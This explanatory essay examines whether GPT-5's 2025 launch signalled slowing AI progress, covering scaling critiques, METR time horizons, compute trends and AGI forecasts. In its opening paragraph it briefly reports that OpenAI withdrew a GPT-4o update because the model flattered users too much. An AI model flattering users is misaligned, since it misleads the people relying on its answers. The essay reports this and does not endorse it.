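Some people judged the prospects for AGI by the launch. Gary Marcus wrote on X that nobody with "intellectual integrity" could still believe that pure scaling would lead to AGI. *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion article carried by Bloomberg Government, based its argument largely on broken workflows. But a company can handle a change badly whatever the quality of its technology, and people can miss an old model that is worse than the new one. They may even miss its faults, such as flattery. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users too much, and it presented GPT-5 as less prone to flattery.

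Later protests make anger look like an even poorer guide to capability. When OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 in November 2026, users who liked the model complained that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was inferior (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). GPT-5.6 was a successor to GPT-5, which had caused the uproar in 2025.

Rising use is also weak evidence of a breakthrough. GPT-5 was new and cheap, and developers routinely try a new model before deciding whether to adopt it, so traffic could double in two days even if the model did nothing its predecessors couldn't. It would be stronger evidence if developers kept using GPT-5 for months and gave it work they had previously reserved for people.

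The wrong answers that users posted matter more to the question of AGI, because a system meant to do most intellectual work must be reliable at easy tasks as well as hard ones. The sum with 5.9 and 5.11 was a real failure. People rarely post correct answers, though, and on the first day a broken router was choosing the model. Screenshots can show that GPT-5 sometimes got simple arithmetic wrong, but estimating how often would require a fixed set of questions and a record of which model answered each one.

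## Did GPT-5 show that progress was slowing?

The jump from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and few people on either side of the argument denied this. Sceptics took it as a sign that language models were approaching their limits. Others thought it was a modest update that OpenAI should not have called GPT-5. Events since August 2025 have not matched the sceptics' forecast, though parts of their diagnosis have held up.

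### The case for a slowdown

A few days after the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He had tried it for about an hour and granted that it was "not a terrible model", but he thought it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released the month before. GPT-5 did worse than Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. One of Marcus's regular sources confirmed that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess.

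Marcus used "hitting a wall" to mean real progress in some respects and none in others. He blamed the lack of progress on distribution shift, the difference between the examples a model is trained on and the cases it is later used on. In 1998 he found that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend a general rule beyond the range of their training examples. If current models share that weakness, more data will widen the range they cover without teaching them the rule. Marcus wanted researchers to try combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning and explicit models of the world.

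His main new evidence was *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Arizona State University. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on an alphabet puzzle, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate step.

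The researchers then tested the models on combinations they had left out of training. The models were right every time on familiar combinations. But a model trained on every pairing except two letter-moves in a row got that pairing right 0.01% of the time, even though it wrote the intermediate step correctly. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and in one example the model gave a four-letter answer to a five-letter question. The failures were easy to fix, since a model quickly learned the missing kind of example when it made up about 0.015% of the data in further training.

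Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on a model's expected error on new questions:

*test error* ≤ *training error* + 2*B*Δ + *a term that shrinks with more training examples*

Here *B* is the largest possible error on one question, and Δ, which runs from 0 to 1, is the distance between the training questions and the new ones. Under this bound, errors can grow with Δ but don't have to. Once Δ reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least *B*, so the bound no longer rules out any possible error. The case for fragile reasoning therefore depends on the experiments.

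Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, doubted that the experiments bear on real reasoning models. The version of the paper he discussed in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* used a model with about 600,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, which he thought too small to reason at all. He also pointed out that applying a fixed sequence of operations is computation rather than reasoning, and that the puzzle never requires a model to change direction the way reasoning models do. He added that people also reason badly outside their own fields. That objection is weak here, because anyone who can move one letter to the end of a word can do it twice.

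A later version of the paper partly addresses the point about size by adding tests on two openly available models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Both failed in similar ways after training on the same puzzles. Marcus still went beyond the evidence when he wrote that the team had found the weakness in "the latest, greatest models". The researchers did not test GPT-5 or its main rivals, and they acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows enough about those models' training data to measure their Δ.

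In The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025), Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport credited the breakthroughs of GPT-3 and GPT-4 to bigger pretraining runs. After GPT-4, the companies kept scaling up but gained less from it, and from autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. His later blog summary, *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, compares pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. On this view, o1, o3 and GPT-5 were refinements of pretrained models that had stopped getting much better, and their benchmark scores exaggerated how much more useful they were.

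Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thought people had mistaken an S-curve for an exponential. Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, shows a steeply rising graph and then zooms out to reveal the same line levelling off. The mathematics supports the warning. A standard S-curve has the form

*f*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

where *L* is the ceiling and *m* the midpoint. Long before the midpoint this is almost exactly *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)), which is an exponential. Early measurements therefore say very little about the ceiling, and they can't tell anyone that it is close, either. Karpf's graph was an illustration and not a fit to data on AI. He also wanted to hold GPT-5 to the standard that its promoters had set. That is a fair test of their honesty, but a model can fall short of extravagant promises while progress continues at its usual rate.

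### The reply and the worry about Washington

*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that GPT-5 was a refinement rather than a significantly bigger model, so nobody should have expected a major leap. It said OpenAI would once have given such an update a name like GPT-4.5, and suggested the company might have avoided the negative headlines if it had called o3 "GPT-5".

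Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, made a similar case in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a good but not leading model, and many people wrongly concluded that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thought they were now making the opposite mistake about OpenAI. OpenAI had released so many models since GPT-4, especially o1 and o3, that people were already used to most of the improvement by August. Dean Ball, who had just left his job as a White House AI adviser, thought the jump from the models of April 2024 to o3 a year later was bigger than the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

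Both newsletters expressed concern that politicians would draw the wrong lesson. Shortly after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", said that the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI". He said that leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself". Mowshowitz quoted Dave Kasten, whose contacts in Washington had begun asking what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure", although many of them barely used AI.

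It is harder to show that the launch changed any policy, though it gave Sacks a new argument for a position he already held. The Financial Times cited analysts who thought the US government was no longer worried about AGI and had turned to selling American chips and models abroad. Mowshowitz, who opposed that policy, replied that the administration had adopted it months earlier.

### The size of the jump

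The answer depends heavily on which older model one compares with GPT-5. On the programming benchmark from the launch broadcast, GPT-5 with reasoning beat GPT-4o by 44 percentage points. It beat o3 by only about six points, with roughly a fifth fewer failures than o3. Peter Wildeford's launch-week review, *GPT-5: a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people*, reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt found no noticeable improvement for mathematical work.

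Comparing models as far back as GPT-3 requires a different measure, because the old benchmarks have become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says o3 had already scored 93% on one popular test of general knowledge. It therefore also looked at the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

METR tests a model on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to attempt most of them too. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people need. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The figure for o3 was 1 hour 32 minutes, as quoted in a LessWrong discussion started by tdko.

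Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which puts GPT-4 at about five and a half minutes. GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by a factor of 36. Dividing the time between two releases by the number of doublings gives a rate of progress:

| Comparison | Time between releases | Growth in time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 33 months | 36 times | about 6.5 months |
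| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | about 29 months | 25 times | about 6 months |
| o3 to GPT-5 | just under 4 months | 1.5 times | about 6.5 months |

By this measure, the rate of progress hardly changed. GPT-5 came out more than two years after GPT-4 but only four months after o3, so people who compared it with o3 saw less of that progress.

The close agreement in the last column is partly luck, because the estimates are imprecise. When METR tested OpenAI's next major coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, its best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, but the plausible range ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. With ranges that wide, the difference between two neighbouring models, such as o3 and GPT-5, could easily be noise. The long trend across many models is more reliable. METR's report on GPT-5 also may not be fully independent, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had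 to approve it before publication.

METR warns against reading too much into the number. A horizon of two hours doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour job. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most office work lacks. In August 2025 METR also reported that AI agents often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would still have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

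So Newport and Marcus had some reason to doubt that better scores meant equally better work. But that doubt applies just as much to GPT-4 and o3, so it gives no reason to think progress slowed in August 2025.

### How much computing power OpenAI used

Marcus presented GPT-5 as a test the scaling hypothesis had failed. That is right only if OpenAI had scaled something up. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If the old pattern had continued, pretraining would have taken around 10^27 arithmetic operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

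Epoch AI attributes the change to cost. Companies had been spending about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. If a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, tripling pretraining adds $400 million, while tripling post-training adds $4 million. With the new methods for reasoning models, tripling post-training was at least as useful. Epoch AI thinks a company could cut pretraining to $20 million and still match the original model. These figures are illustrative, and OpenAI's real ones are uncertain.

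This undercuts Marcus's use of GPT-5 as evidence. It does less damage to Newport's argument, because he had said that companies turned away from bigger pretraining runs when the returns fell. GPT-4.5 came from such a run, and Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI was dismayed to find it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Epoch AI also warned that if companies kept expanding post-training at the same pace, it would take up a large part of the whole budget within about a year. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs for GPT-6, as new data centres opened.

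### What has happened since

If Newport was right that pretraining had run its course, OpenAI's models should have stopped getting much better at predicting text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published data that can test this. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the models' pretraining loss, or prediction error, on unseen code from OpenAI.

For most of the period, the record looks much as Newport described. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of 13 models for METR, found that pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. It then began to fall by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) concluded in a post that pretraining is not plateauing.

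It is less clear what caused the change. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, applying two years of accumulated research. If so, the slow period reflected one company's difficulties more than a limit of the method, and the recent pace may not last. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of capability show no matching break. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers.

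Newport's other claim, that post-training could only enhance a pretrained model, has held up less well. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from a test that allows a model five attempts at a program and no outside tools. Companies had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work, so Newport was right that the gains were uneven.

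Time horizons also kept growing. Within five months of GPT-5's launch, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), about twice GPT-5's horizon. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the full title of its newest results, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

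The strongest evidence that AI progress had not stalled comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI described it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it.

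No model could have copied these results from its training data, because nobody had found them before. Someone who shares Marcus's view could answer that each step resembled something in the data, or that search and proof-checking tools did part of the work, so pure scaling remains unproven. But Marcus had used distribution shift to explain why companies kept failing to build much better models, and they have since built them, so the weakness may be real but not the obstacle he thought it was.

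Unlike most work, mathematics and programming have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning depends on such checks. Models did poorly on the new METR tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Marcus's description of a wall included "real progress on some dimensions", and on this evidence it still applies, though progress on those dimensions has been far greater than he expected.

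### Whether AGI requires continual learning

None of these results is direct evidence about the gap that Altman named at the GPT-5 briefing. Pretraining loss describes a model that has finished learning. A proof solves a single problem, however hard. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and compares the model to a new hire or a freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Even a model with a 100-hour horizon on such tasks might not be able to do the work of an employee who has learned from ten years on the job.

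One could reply that a model doesn't need to learn as people do if it can read a project's whole history each time, or if its maker trains a successor every few months. This might be enough for programming, where most of the relevant knowledge is written down. It seems less likely to work for jobs that depend on knowing particular colleagues or customers.

The requirement was fairly new. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, a blog post from the time, says that Altman had never pointed to this gap before, as far as its author knew. It compares AI to video game graphics, which looked astonishing each year until the next year's games showed what was missing. A sceptic could take this pattern as proof that each claim of being close was premature, while an enthusiast could see a shrinking list of missing abilities.

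### When AGI might arrive

The shortest forecasts rely on AI speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

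Other forecasters expect to wait decades. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. The milestone was also stricter than most definitions of AGI, since falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay it.

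Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how much the date matters. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the effects to be determined by how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A model that designed an evaluation METR's staff wanted to use would test this view better than more proofs would, because proofs are verifiable.
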